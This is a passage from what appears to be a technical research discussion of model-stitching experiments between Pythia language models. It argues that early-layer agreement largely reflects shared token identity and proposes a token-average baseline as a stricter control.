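The first two controls seem to be missing for stitches between language models, and the second matters most. Gabriel and colleagues found agreement of 0.90 to 0.93 at the embedding layer, before any model has processed the text. This was higher than at any later depth, and they attribute it to the words the texts have in common. Wu and Khosla found that in the first layer, scrambled sentences agreed with the originals almost as well as intact sentences did, and better than paraphrases did. Early states therefore mostly reflect which words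 are present.

Token identity can also stay readable in the middle layers, as Kao and colleagues found with BERT. Even if the stitching map carries over only token identity, the target's remaining layers can combine the tokens through attention and predict text from them.

An untrained source doesn't fully test this explanation. Its random embeddings identify each token, but an affine map from 512 coordinates can't assign 50,000 tokens to arbitrary places in the target's stream. Trained embeddings put similar words close together, which makes them much easier to map. A poor result from an untrained source would show that the map isn't sufficient on its own, but not that the trained source contributes more than word identity.

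A stricter control would use no source model. It would replace each of the target's states with the target's average state for that token, computed over a large amount of text, and then run the remaining layers. This would give the later layers everything that token identity alone can predict about the state. The stitch from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M had a loss of 3.99 nats. If the token averages gave a loss of 4.1, the stitch would be carrying little information beyond token identity. If they gave 7, most of the stitch's success would have to come from what the smaller model had computed about the context.
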